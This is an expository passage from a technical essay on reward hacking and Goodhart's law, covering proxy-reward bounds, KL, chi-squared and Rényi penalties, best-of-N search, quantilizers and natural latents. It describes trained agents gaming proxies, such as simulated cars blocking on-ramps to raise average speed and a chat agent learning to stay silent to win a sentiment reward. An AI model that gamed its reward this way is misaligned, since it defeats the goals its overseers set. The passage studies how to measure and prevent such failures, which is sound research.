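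One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed alone makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which lets highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

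Let ΔU and ΔV be the gains in average proxy and true reward over the base policy, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r

for every policy that visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the average under the new policy of the ratio between them, minus 1. The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r², both in standardized units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), so any gain in the proxy beyond this must come from the true reward.

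The bound closely resembles the stopping rule, because a correlation r is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is its sine. Unlike the stopping rule, the bound weights each state and action by how often the base policy visits it. This means r can be estimated from ordinary data, but the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the base policy.

The theorem requires only finite variances, not independence or a light tail, but it guarantees improvement only for modest amounts of selection. Selecting the top fraction f of a distribution gives χ² = 1/f − 1. If the proxy is normally distributed and r = 0.9, the bound guarantees an improvement only down to about the top 4%, or less than 5 bits of selection. With r = 0.99, the guarantee extends to about the top 0.2%, or 9 bits. Stronger selection may still help, but a correlation alone cannot guarantee it.

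The bound also shows that a KL penalty can miss changes that produce a large chi-squared divergence. In the earlier power-law example, the policy that gained 15 points, almost all of them error, has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. The chi-squared figure is so much larger because it averages the probability ratios themselves rather than their logarithms.

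Another problem is that the usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state rather than how often the policy visits each state. Suppose an agent stays in a good state until it takes one particular action, which moves it permanently to a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.999, a base policy that takes this action once in 1,000 steps spends half of its discounted time in the bad state. If training doubles the rate to one in 500, this share rises to two thirds, yet the action probabilities in the good state differ by only 0.0004 nats. Even the discounted sum over all steps is only 0.13 nats. If the proxy gives one point for every step in the bad state, the agent's discounted return rises by 167 points, even though no single reward is large.

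Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on the divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement. For any correlation r below 1 and any penalty that increases with the average divergence, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward. This holds for KL, chi-squared and many other divergences. The environment in the proof depends on the penalty, so the result does not show that every penalty fails in a given environment. In a known environment, increasing the penalty's weight can make the possible loss arbitrarily small, but it also limits the possible gain.

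For a language model that writes a single answer, the KL divergence over actions equals the KL divergence over occupancy, for the same reason that Kwa and colleagues could extend their theorem to language models. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ once training includes multi-turn conversations or tool use.

They tested the penalties in five environments. For the occupancy penalty, they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

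| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
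| Watering tomatoes (grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell well below that of the base policy in every environment. The difference between the penalties is clearest for insulin dosing, where the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that is slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each step can eventually bring glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty on actions did not help here, while the penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalty closed only 11% of that gap.

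These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding that weight requires measuring the true reward. Performance also depends on what the penalty applies to. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty on the states visited alone reached −2.18, barely better than the base policy and worse than a penalty on actions.

The bound can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, but no policy makes the right-hand side of the inequality positive. Maximizing the right-hand side is still safe, because it is zero for the base policy.

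*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against the entire set of proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than just one. Karwowski and colleagues had earlier derived an objective with a similar purpose, which maximizes the worst case over all possible true rewards within an angle θ of the proxy.

Errors in how a proxy scores other outputs can slow training, or keep it from reaching the best output, even if the proxy ranks that output first and perfect optimization would find it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps toward higher reward. If a bad output has a middling proxy reward that is above the policy's current average, training first makes that output more likely and can then stall near it.

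## What a small KL divergence guarantees after selection

So far the error has been the difference between two numbers, the proxy and the target. Hopes about shared concepts usually rest on another kind of closeness, a small KL divergence between two models of the same plans and outcomes. Let P be an AI's model and Q an accurate one, each a joint distribution over plans and their outcomes, with KL(P‖Q) at most ε. The AI then searches for plans and keeps only those in some set. Let A be the event that a plan belongs to this set. A is improbable before the search and certain after it, so we need to know how far P and Q can disagree about the outcomes of plans in A.

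### How selection multiplies the divergence

The chain rule splits the KL divergence into the disagreement about whether A occurs, the disagreement within A and the disagreement outside A:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(whether A occurs) + P(A)·KL(P‖Q given A) + P(not A)·KL(P‖Q given not A).

None of the terms can be negative, so the middle one is at most ε. Dividing by P(A) gives

KL(P‖Q given A) ≤ ε/P(A).

With b bits of selection, P(A) is 2^(−b) and the bound is ε·2^b, so each further bit doubles it.

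The bound can be reached. Suppose P and Q agree on how often A occurs and on everything outside A. The first and last terms are then zero, and the whole divergence comes from the plans the search keeps. If these plans are good with probability 1 under P and probability s under Q, the divergence within A is ln(1/s), so s can be as low as e^(−ε·2^b). The table shows this for ε = 0.01 nats.

| Bits of selection | Bound on the KL given A, in nats | Lowest chance under Q that a selected plan is good |
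|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 7 | 1.28 | 28% |
| 10 | 10.24 | 0.004% |

After 10 bits of optimization, the AI may be certain that the selected plans are good when the real probability that they are good is about 0.00004. Even then, the two models' estimates of how often a random plan is good differ by less than 0.001.

The result is this bad only if the search selects plans on which the models disagree. If we divide the plans into 1,024 equally likely groups and pick one at random, the average divergence within the chosen group is still at most 0.01 nats, by the chain rule. At most one group can have a divergence of 10.24 nats. But an AI that ranks plans by its own estimates picks from the groups with the highest chance of success under P, including a group of bad plans that are certain to succeed under P.

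Reversing the direction of the divergence makes little difference. If KL(Q‖P) is at most 0.01 instead, the chance of success can't be 100% under P and lower under Q, because the divergence would then be infinite. But it can still be 99.996% under P and zero under Q. Even if both divergences are at most 0.01, the chance can be 99.996% under P and 0.004% under Q.

The reverse bound also has Q(A) in the denominator instead of P(A). The two are equal if A depends only on the plan and both models use the same known distribution of plans. If their plan distributions can differ, Q(A) might be zero. For an event with P(A) = 1/1024, setting Q(A) to zero adds only 0.001 nats to KL(Q‖P), but Q then makes no prediction about the selected plans.

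Without selection, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats is fairly reassuring. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between P and Q by at most √(KL/2), which is about 0.07 here. If plans are worth between 0 and 10 points, their average value differs by at most about 0.7 points.

After b bits of selection, Pinsker's inequality still holds with ε·2^b in place of ε, so each bit multiplies the permitted difference in probabilities by 1.41. With ε = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 after 7.6 bits and becomes useless. For the bound to keep probabilities within 0.1 of each other, ε would have to be at most 0.00002 nats for 10 bits of selection and about 2 × 10^(−14) nats for 40 bits.

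### Defects that small searches miss

One could ignore the models' probabilities and simply measure how well best-of-N does. Gui and colleagues prove a lemma on "invisible tails" that limits what such measurements can show. As before, let g(u) be the expected target of an outcome whose score lies at quantile u. Take two such curves that agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of scores. For every N, the expected targets under best-of-N differ by at most

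(range of the target)·(1 − (1 − δ)^N),

which is at most Nδ times the range. The proof is short. The two cases can differ only if the winner lies in the top δ, and this happens only if at least one of the N samples does. The bound is exact when the curves differ by the full range throughout the top δ.

If the defect affects the top 1 in 1,024 scores and turns right answers into wrong ones, it lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point at N = 10, by 9 at N = 100 and by 62 at N = 1,000. At N = 10,000 hardly any right answers remain. The defect has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, then spoils nearly all the right answers within about a tenfold increase in N. The earlier result on rare contamination was similar, but it described an error independent of the target, whereas the lemma assumes nothing about the error.

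As with contamination, results from a finite sample can't guarantee how a larger search will perform. For any tested range up to K samples and any tolerance, Gui and colleagues construct a second curve that stays within the tolerance at every N up to K, but on which best-of-N eventually does no better than a random pick. For K = 1,000, a tolerance of one percentage point and a target between 0 and 1, changing the top 1 in 100,000 scores is enough.

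Random checks have the same limit. Someone who examines 3,000 random plans and finds no serious error can be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 has one. Under that bound, serious errors could change the result in at most about 1% of searches over ten plans, but the bound hardly restricts what a search over several thousand might find.

A change in g at quantile u most affects the step from N to N + 1 samples when N is u/(1 − u), so a fault at the 99th percentile matters most around N = 99. This is why, with Student t errors, the best N depended on the degrees of freedom ν and hardly on the scale. The hazard slope of such an error peaks when the error is √ν times its scale, and the chance of exceeding that point is the same for every scale. Gui and colleagues estimate the best N as 1 divided by this chance, which gives 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5, close to the exact values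 they calculated.

### Why small divergences do not chain

The KL penalty keeps a trained policy near a base model, which engineers often trust because it imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy can still be far from human behavior, even when both have a small KL divergence from the base model.

Their first proof takes two lines. Suppose a trusted agent never takes a certain action, while its imitator takes it with probability 0.5%. The divergence of the trusted agent from the imitator is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted agent, because the policy sometimes takes the action that the agent never takes.

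The problem comes from the direction of each divergence. Training an imitator to predict the trusted agent makes KL(agent‖imitator) small, which ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to what the agent does, but limits much less tightly the probability it gives to things the agent would never do. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits KL(policy‖imitator), so a policy can still take those actions if the imitator gives them some probability. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the policy could raise the probability of the forbidden action from 0.5% to about 1.8%.

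Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must leave such probability in new situations, because it doesn't know enough to rule the actions out. Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that averages over all computable models, each with a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits. (This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out.)

The proof takes any model in this mixture and adds an instruction to its program to search for a policy whose expected proxy reward exceeds a value v, and follow it, once a certain event E has occurred. If this instruction takes Δ extra bits, the new model's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the old one's. The two models make identical predictions until E happens, so training data from before then can't change their relative weights. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's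 probability belongs to models that follow the high-reward policy. An agent can therefore adopt this policy with at most about Δ bits of KL divergence over the rest of its life.

Δ depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the event and the value to reach, plus a constant for the search code. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved or on how long the agent will act. If Δ were 1,000 bits and the agent took another million actions, Δ would average 0.001 bits per action.

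More training data helps only because it makes simple unprecedented events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the policy's KL divergence, so a limit on total KL divergence well below Δ might still exclude the policy. It also shows only that such a policy exists. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, so they tested parts of the argument on a real model.

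In the experiment, an agent plays a teacher chatting with a student, and its reward is how positive a sentiment model rates the student's replies. The language model Mixtral generates the student's lines and is also the agent's base policy. The agent has a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation instead of a penalty.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing too, and the sentiment model scored this as neutral (0.5). Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing it used little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior, with moderate success. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the same budget was spread over more tokens. Cohen and colleagues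 therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

They infer that the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data. A policy that is always silent has a divergence of more than 10 nats from anyone who is silent in fewer than about one in 22,000 conversations, and they find it implausible that teachers are silent even that often. But nobody measured how often teachers are silent, and the 10-nat agent was not always silent. If it had been silent in only half of its conversations, the same inference would require teachers to be silent in fewer than about one in two billion. The experiment clearly shows that an agent can use a small KL budget to push a base model into a simple, unhelpful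 pattern, but it is weaker evidence about the agent's distance from people.

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is a worse constraint than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that when it is limited instead, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy is the trusted agent itself. A limit of 0.01 would let a policy take an action 1% of the time that the agent never takes, whereas any finite KL divergence from the agent rules that action out.

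Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator uses the minimums, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.8, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true model of the trusted agent is in the set, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the agent's, so KL(policy‖agent) is at most KL(policy‖imitator). Suitable settings can make the probability that the true model stays in the set forever arbitrarily close to 1.

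This closes the gap between imitator and agent, but no one knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and people must remain available to help it. In a bad case, it gives every action zero probability and never acts. Even directly limiting a policy's KL divergence from the trusted agent protects mainly against actions the agent never takes. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy may take an action about half the time even if the agent takes it only once in a billion cases.

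### Closeness that survives selection

Rényi divergences respond more strongly than KL to large probability ratios. For an order α above 1, the divergence of P from Q is

ln(E_P[(P/Q)^(α−1)])/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues note that it equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q as α goes to infinity.

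The argument for KL also works for these divergences. In the worst case, P and Q again differ only on the selected plans, and P assigns probability 1 to their being good. Each row of the table sets a different measure to 0.01 and gives the lowest chance of success under Q.

| Measure with the value 0.01 | After 10 bits | After 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.00004 | 10^(−4554) |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.089 | 0.0001 |
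| Rényi divergence of order 11 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under a KL bound, each further bit of selection squares the lowest possible chance. Under a chi-squared bound, each further bit eventually halves it, and under a Rényi bound of order 11, each reduces it by about 7%. All of these bounds limit averages, so enough selection can still push the lowest possible chance toward zero. Only a bound on the probability ratio itself gives a guarantee that doesn't weaken with more selection.

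The proof for ratios takes two lines. Suppose P/Q lies between 1/r and r for every combination of plan and outcome. Then for any events A and B,

P(B given A) = P(A and B)/P(A) ≤ r·Q(A and B)/(Q(A)/r) = r²·Q(B given A),

and the same steps with P and Q exchanged give the lower bound. The number of bits does not appear. With r = 1.1, a plan that the AI regards as a certain success has a real chance of at least 83%, even if the AI found it among a trillion others. If both models agree on how often A occurs, r² becomes r and the chance is at least 91%.

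Such a bound protects the target, since B can be the event that the outcome is truly good. But it requires P to be accurate for every plan, including plans too rare to appear in any training set. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it only reduces an average log ratio. Sampling cannot verify the bound either. We can check the ratio for any particular plan if we can compute both probabilities, but a plan we have not examined may still violate the bound. In practice, a ratio bound between two models therefore has to come from how they were built.

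### Quantilizers

Limiting the ratio between a policy and its base distribution is much easier, because an engineer controls how the policy selects actions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that limits this ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the trades a human might make, ranked by expected profit, rather than taking the action with the highest expected profit.

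A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so the average of any nonnegative loss rises by a factor of at most 1/q, as in Demski and Garrabrant's bound. If a human trader would cause a crash with probability one in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% of the trader's actions would cause one with probability at most one in 10,000.

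Taylor also proved that this is the best possible trade-off when we don't know where the hidden costs lie. No policy with the same largest ratio has a better guarantee, because all of the cost might fall on the action whose probability rose most. Among policies whose largest ratio stays within a given limit, quantilizing achieves the highest proxy value.

The fraction q should not be too small. Suppose an action's true value is its proxy value minus a hidden cost, and that under the base distribution the proxy is standard normal and the hidden cost averages 0.01. Then the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy value minus 0.01/q.

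| Fraction kept | Average proxy value | Largest possible average cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Keeping about the top 2.6%, or a little over 5 bits of selection, gives the best guarantee. As the fraction kept, q, falls, the proxy value rises slowly, while the possible loss rises in proportion to 1/q.

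This guarantee protects the target, and an engineer can enforce the ratio by sampling from the base distribution. Verifying the base cost is harder, because crashes that occur once in a million trades rarely appear in records of human trading. The cost must also count harms without subtracting benefits. Suppose some human trades do enormous hidden harm and others do as much hidden good. Their hidden effects average zero, but the quantilizer might choose only from the harmful ones, so the zero average doesn't limit the harm.

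A third limitation is that the 1/q bound for a single day does not cover harms that require actions on several days. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions on each of ten days may be 10^10 times as likely as a human to carry out a particular ten-day plan. Quantilizing over whole ten-day plans would restore the bound, but the agent would then need a good base distribution of such plans.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. It makes no outcome more than N times as likely as under the base distribution, because each of the N samples has the base probability of being that outcome. The average hidden cost is therefore at most N times its base average, which matches the factor in the invisible-tails lemma.

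### Chi-squared limits and the average error

A limit on the largest ratio excludes policies that multiply the probability of some harmless action by a large factor, while a chi-squared limit restricts only the average ratio. The argument behind Laidlaw and colleagues' bound also applies directly to the error. If the error has standard deviation σ under the base distribution, its average can rise by at most σ·√χ² under a new policy. The policy's gain in target is therefore at least its gain in proxy minus σ·√χ².

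As in their bound, a finite variance is enough for a limit on χ² to bound the rise in average error. If the error's tail is x^(−3) for x above 1, its standard deviation is 0.87, and a policy with χ² = 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87. But Kwa and colleagues showed that the average error can rise without limit even as the KL divergence approaches zero.

For example, suppose one policy always gives a reply that the base model gives 1% of the time. A second policy behaves like the base model, except that 1% of the time it gives a reply that the base model gives once in a million. Their KL divergences are 4.6 and 0.08 nats, so the second looks far safer, but their chi-squared divergences are both about 100. The chi-squared comparison is the correct one here. If σ is 1, the first policy's reply can have an error of about 10 and the second policy's rare reply an error of about 1,000,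 so either policy's average error can reach about 10.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a method for training language models on human comparisons. Their method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm in the objective with a function that in effect adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

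Their guarantee concerns how much data training requires. They measure how well the data cover a policy by the average of its probability ratio to the base model, which is 1 + χ². The amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends only on that policy's coverage. It therefore does about as well as the best policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the base model. Methods that optimize the learned reward as if it were accurate generally need enough data to cover every policy they might choose. Huang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes partly from algorithms that use their data badly, and not only from a lack of information in the data.

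The guarantee applies to the true reward, which is the target, but it protects only against errors that come from too little data. It assumes that the true reward has a maximum and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer to another depend on the difference between their rewards. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, the method treats flattery as part of the true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the same kind of guarantee for more general patterns of preference.

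A chi-squared limit restricts how often a policy can give excellent answers that the base model rarely gives. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer has a χ² of about a million, however good the answer is. χ² can also be hard to measure. In the power-law example with a threshold of one million, it comes almost entirely from the rare extreme texts, which a sample of 1,000 texts would probably miss. The variance of the error is equally hard to estimate if rare errors contribute most of it.

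### Rényi penalties and the proxy

Zhang and colleagues study rewards with tails no heavier than e^(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, which they call sub-Weibull. With θ = 2 the tail is like that of a normal distribution, with θ = 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it may be heavy. They prove that for any policy whose Rényi divergence from the base model is D, at an order α above 1, the average reward rises by at most

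C·(2^(1/θ)·(D + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the reward and c depends on α and θ. So at a fixed Rényi divergence the reward can't rise without limit, even if its tail is like e^(−√x). The bound is loose, however, and does not go to zero with the divergence. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, it is at least 8.9 times C even for a policy identical to the base model.

The form of the best policy helps explain the difference from KL. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy favours a text with reward 20 over one with reward 10 by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the base model. Zhang and colleagues show that under a Rényi limit of order 2, the factor is the ratio of the amounts by which the two rewards exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 0, the factor is only 2. Texts with rewards below the threshold get no probability.

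Power laws have heavier tails than any sub-Weibull distribution, so the theorem does not cover them. A Rényi limit of high enough order α still limits the average reward, because Hölder's inequality requires only that the reward's moment of order α/(α − 1) be finite. For a tail of x^(−1.5), the variance is infinite, so order 2 gives no limit, but order 4 does. Higher orders work for heavier tails but restrict the policy more, and they are harder to check because they depend even more on the rarest texts.

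The theorem limits the proxy reward but does not determine how much of any increase comes from the target. Zhang and colleagues also apply it to best-of-N, whose Rényi divergence is at most ln N, and find that the proxy reward grows no faster than about (ln N)^(1/θ). They take this to mean that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But when the judge's errors were normally distributed and proportional to a plan's effect, the scores grew only like √(ln N), and an unlimited search still ended with the worst plans. A guarantee for the target would require applying the theorem to the error itself and subtracting the resulting bound from the gain in proxy reward. This requires knowing the error's scale and tail under the base model, and with constants this large, the guaranteed gain would often be negative.

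## Approximate natural latents and what their error bounds promise

Two models can make identical predictions using quite different internal variables, so identical predictions don't show that the models share any concepts. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that most human concepts summarize the information that one part of the world carries about distant parts, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same summaries. If he is right, an AI that predicts the world well would contain something close to the human concept of a tree, or perhaps of a good plan, and engineers could use that concept as a target. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to prove a version of this hypothesis, with explicit bounds on the errors.

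### Two conditions on a shared concept

Suppose a sealed container holds a gas at equilibrium, and let Y1 and Y2 be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two distant parts of it. If the molecules in one part are fast, those in the other probably are too. But for someone who already knows the temperature and pressure, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the other. Either part alone is also enough to calculate both quantities very precisely. A natural latent is a variable Λ with both of these properties:

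- Mediation: Y1 and Y2 are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: Y1 alone determines Λ, and so does Y2 alone.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use temperature as their example, which is enough by itself if the amount of gas is known.

Neither condition is enough on its own. The complete state of Y1 is a mediator, because once you know it, Y2 adds no information about Y1. But you can't work out that state from Y2. You can tell from either part that the container holds a gas, but that doesn't explain why fast molecules in one part go with fast molecules in the other.

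### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator, so that Y1 and Y2 are independent given Λ, and let R be redundant, so that R = f1(Y1) = f2(Y2) for some functions f1 and f2. Then f1(Y1) and f2(Y2) are also independent given Λ. But they are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So R has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

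Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of Y1 and Y2, and each explains it with a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever mediator he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it by the argument above. Conversely, Bob could use Y1 or Y2 as his latent, since both are mediators. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they are the same concept with different labels.

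The only similarity the theorem requires between Alice's mind and Bob's is that they agree on the distribution and on how to divide the observations into Y1 and Y2. It shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, the agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

### Errors measured in bits

Real variables rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the departure from each as a KL divergence. For mediation, they compare the actual joint distribution of Y1, Y2 and Λ with one in which Y1 and Y2 are independent given Λ. The divergence is the information Y1 and Y2 still share given Λ.

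For redundancy, the error is the divergence between the actual distribution and one that draws two copies of Λ separately, given Y1. The copies will sometimes differ unless Y1 determines Λ. This divergence simplifies to the conditional entropy H(Λ|Y1), the average number of bits someone who knows Y1 would still need to specify Λ. The same applies to Y2.

If the mediation error of Λ is at most ε_med and both redundancy errors of R are at most ε_red, then

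H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ and then learns Y1. At most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R remain. The information Y1 adds about R is at most the information Y1 shares with Y2 given Λ (at most ε_med) plus the uncertainty about R that remains given Y2 (at most ε_red). The uncertainty about R given Λ alone is therefore at most ε_med + 2ε_red. If Alice's and Bob's latents both have errors of at most ε, each has an entropy of at most 3ε given the other.

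In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and finds the median result, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero here, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

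*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy means that some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does, because a standard inequality shows that the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If the conditional entropy is 0.12 bits, someone who knows the bias can guess the majority with at most a 6% chance of error.

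### How natural a latent can be

In Carol's example, neither the majority nor the bias comes close to meeting both conditions. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained. The bias explains all of them, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly, so its entropy given one batch is infinite.

A weaker form of redundancy avoids this last problem. It counts only the information that Y2 adds about Λ once Y1 is known, and the reverse. A latent that meets this weaker condition is called stochastic because it may contain random noise that neither observation reveals. A latent with low entropy given each observation is called deterministic. Even under the weaker condition, the redundancy error of the coin's bias is about half a bit. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains that a second batch doubles the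 data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information however long the batches are.

Exact natural latents are very rare. If every combination of values of Y1 and Y2 has some chance of occurring, f1(Y1) and f2(Y2) are always equal only if both are constant. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) notes that generic distributions have no exact natural latent, and neither do two normal variables with a correlation strictly between 0 and 1.

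*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how small the errors can be for normally distributed variables, under the weaker form of redundancy. The best compromise between the two conditions leaves a correlation of ρ/(1 + ρ) unexplained, where ρ is the original correlation. The resulting errors are as follows.

| Correlation of Y1 and Y2 | Information they share, in bits | Lowest achievable value of the larger error, in bits |
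|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | 6.14 | 0.21 |

The error rises toward 0.21 bits as the variables become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. An error of 0.21 bits is negligible for a temperature that both parts of a gas determine to 20 binary digits. It is much more serious for a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a plan is safe, which contains at most one bit. With errors of 0.21 bits, the translation theorem would allow each agent's latent to have up to 0.62 bits of entropy given the other's. These figures apply only to a single pair of normal variables, and discrete concepts can have much smaller errors.

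### A proof that failed and its replacement

Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give the cleaner translation theorem. Wentworth and David Lorell therefore wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) proves this, with the deterministic latent's errors at most about nine times as large as the stochastic latent's.

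The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* about replacing a latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given Y2. The lemma's proof scales all the errors down to tiny values, then approximates KL divergence as a squared distance. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step is invalid. The approximation is accurate only when the ratios of the probabilities are close to 1, but scaling shrinks the probabilities along with the differences between them, so the ratios do not approach 1. In their first counterexample, resampling made the error more than ten times as large, and in a later family of counterexamples the factor grows without limit.

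In these counterexamples, nearly all of the probability is on a single outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own calculations but assumed they were numerical errors. While investigating, they thought there was an over 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

A year later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a replacement in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He had spent about a month using language models to construct a proof that the Lean proof checker could verify. The proof shows that for any two finite observables, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. A commenter who had independently formalized the same conjecture confirmed that the new proof also covers their version. Other commenters reported lowering the constant to 698 and then to 96, and showing that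 it must be at least 1.948.

The translation theorem assumes a deterministic latent, so it doesn't depend on this result. But the constant matters when starting from a stochastic latent. With a constant of 96, a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.1 bits. With a constant of 1,771, that bound rises to 1.8 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is close to 2.

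### Two nearly perfect latents with nothing in common

The translation theorem also assumes that the agents agree exactly on the distribution of the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that if their distributions are merely close in KL divergence, their natural latents need not contain nearly the same information.

A channel takes a million random bits, Y1, as input and produces an output, Y2, of the same length. Y2 is an exact copy of Y1 if the channel works, and is random and independent of Y1 if the channel is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2^(−50) to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns that probability to its working.

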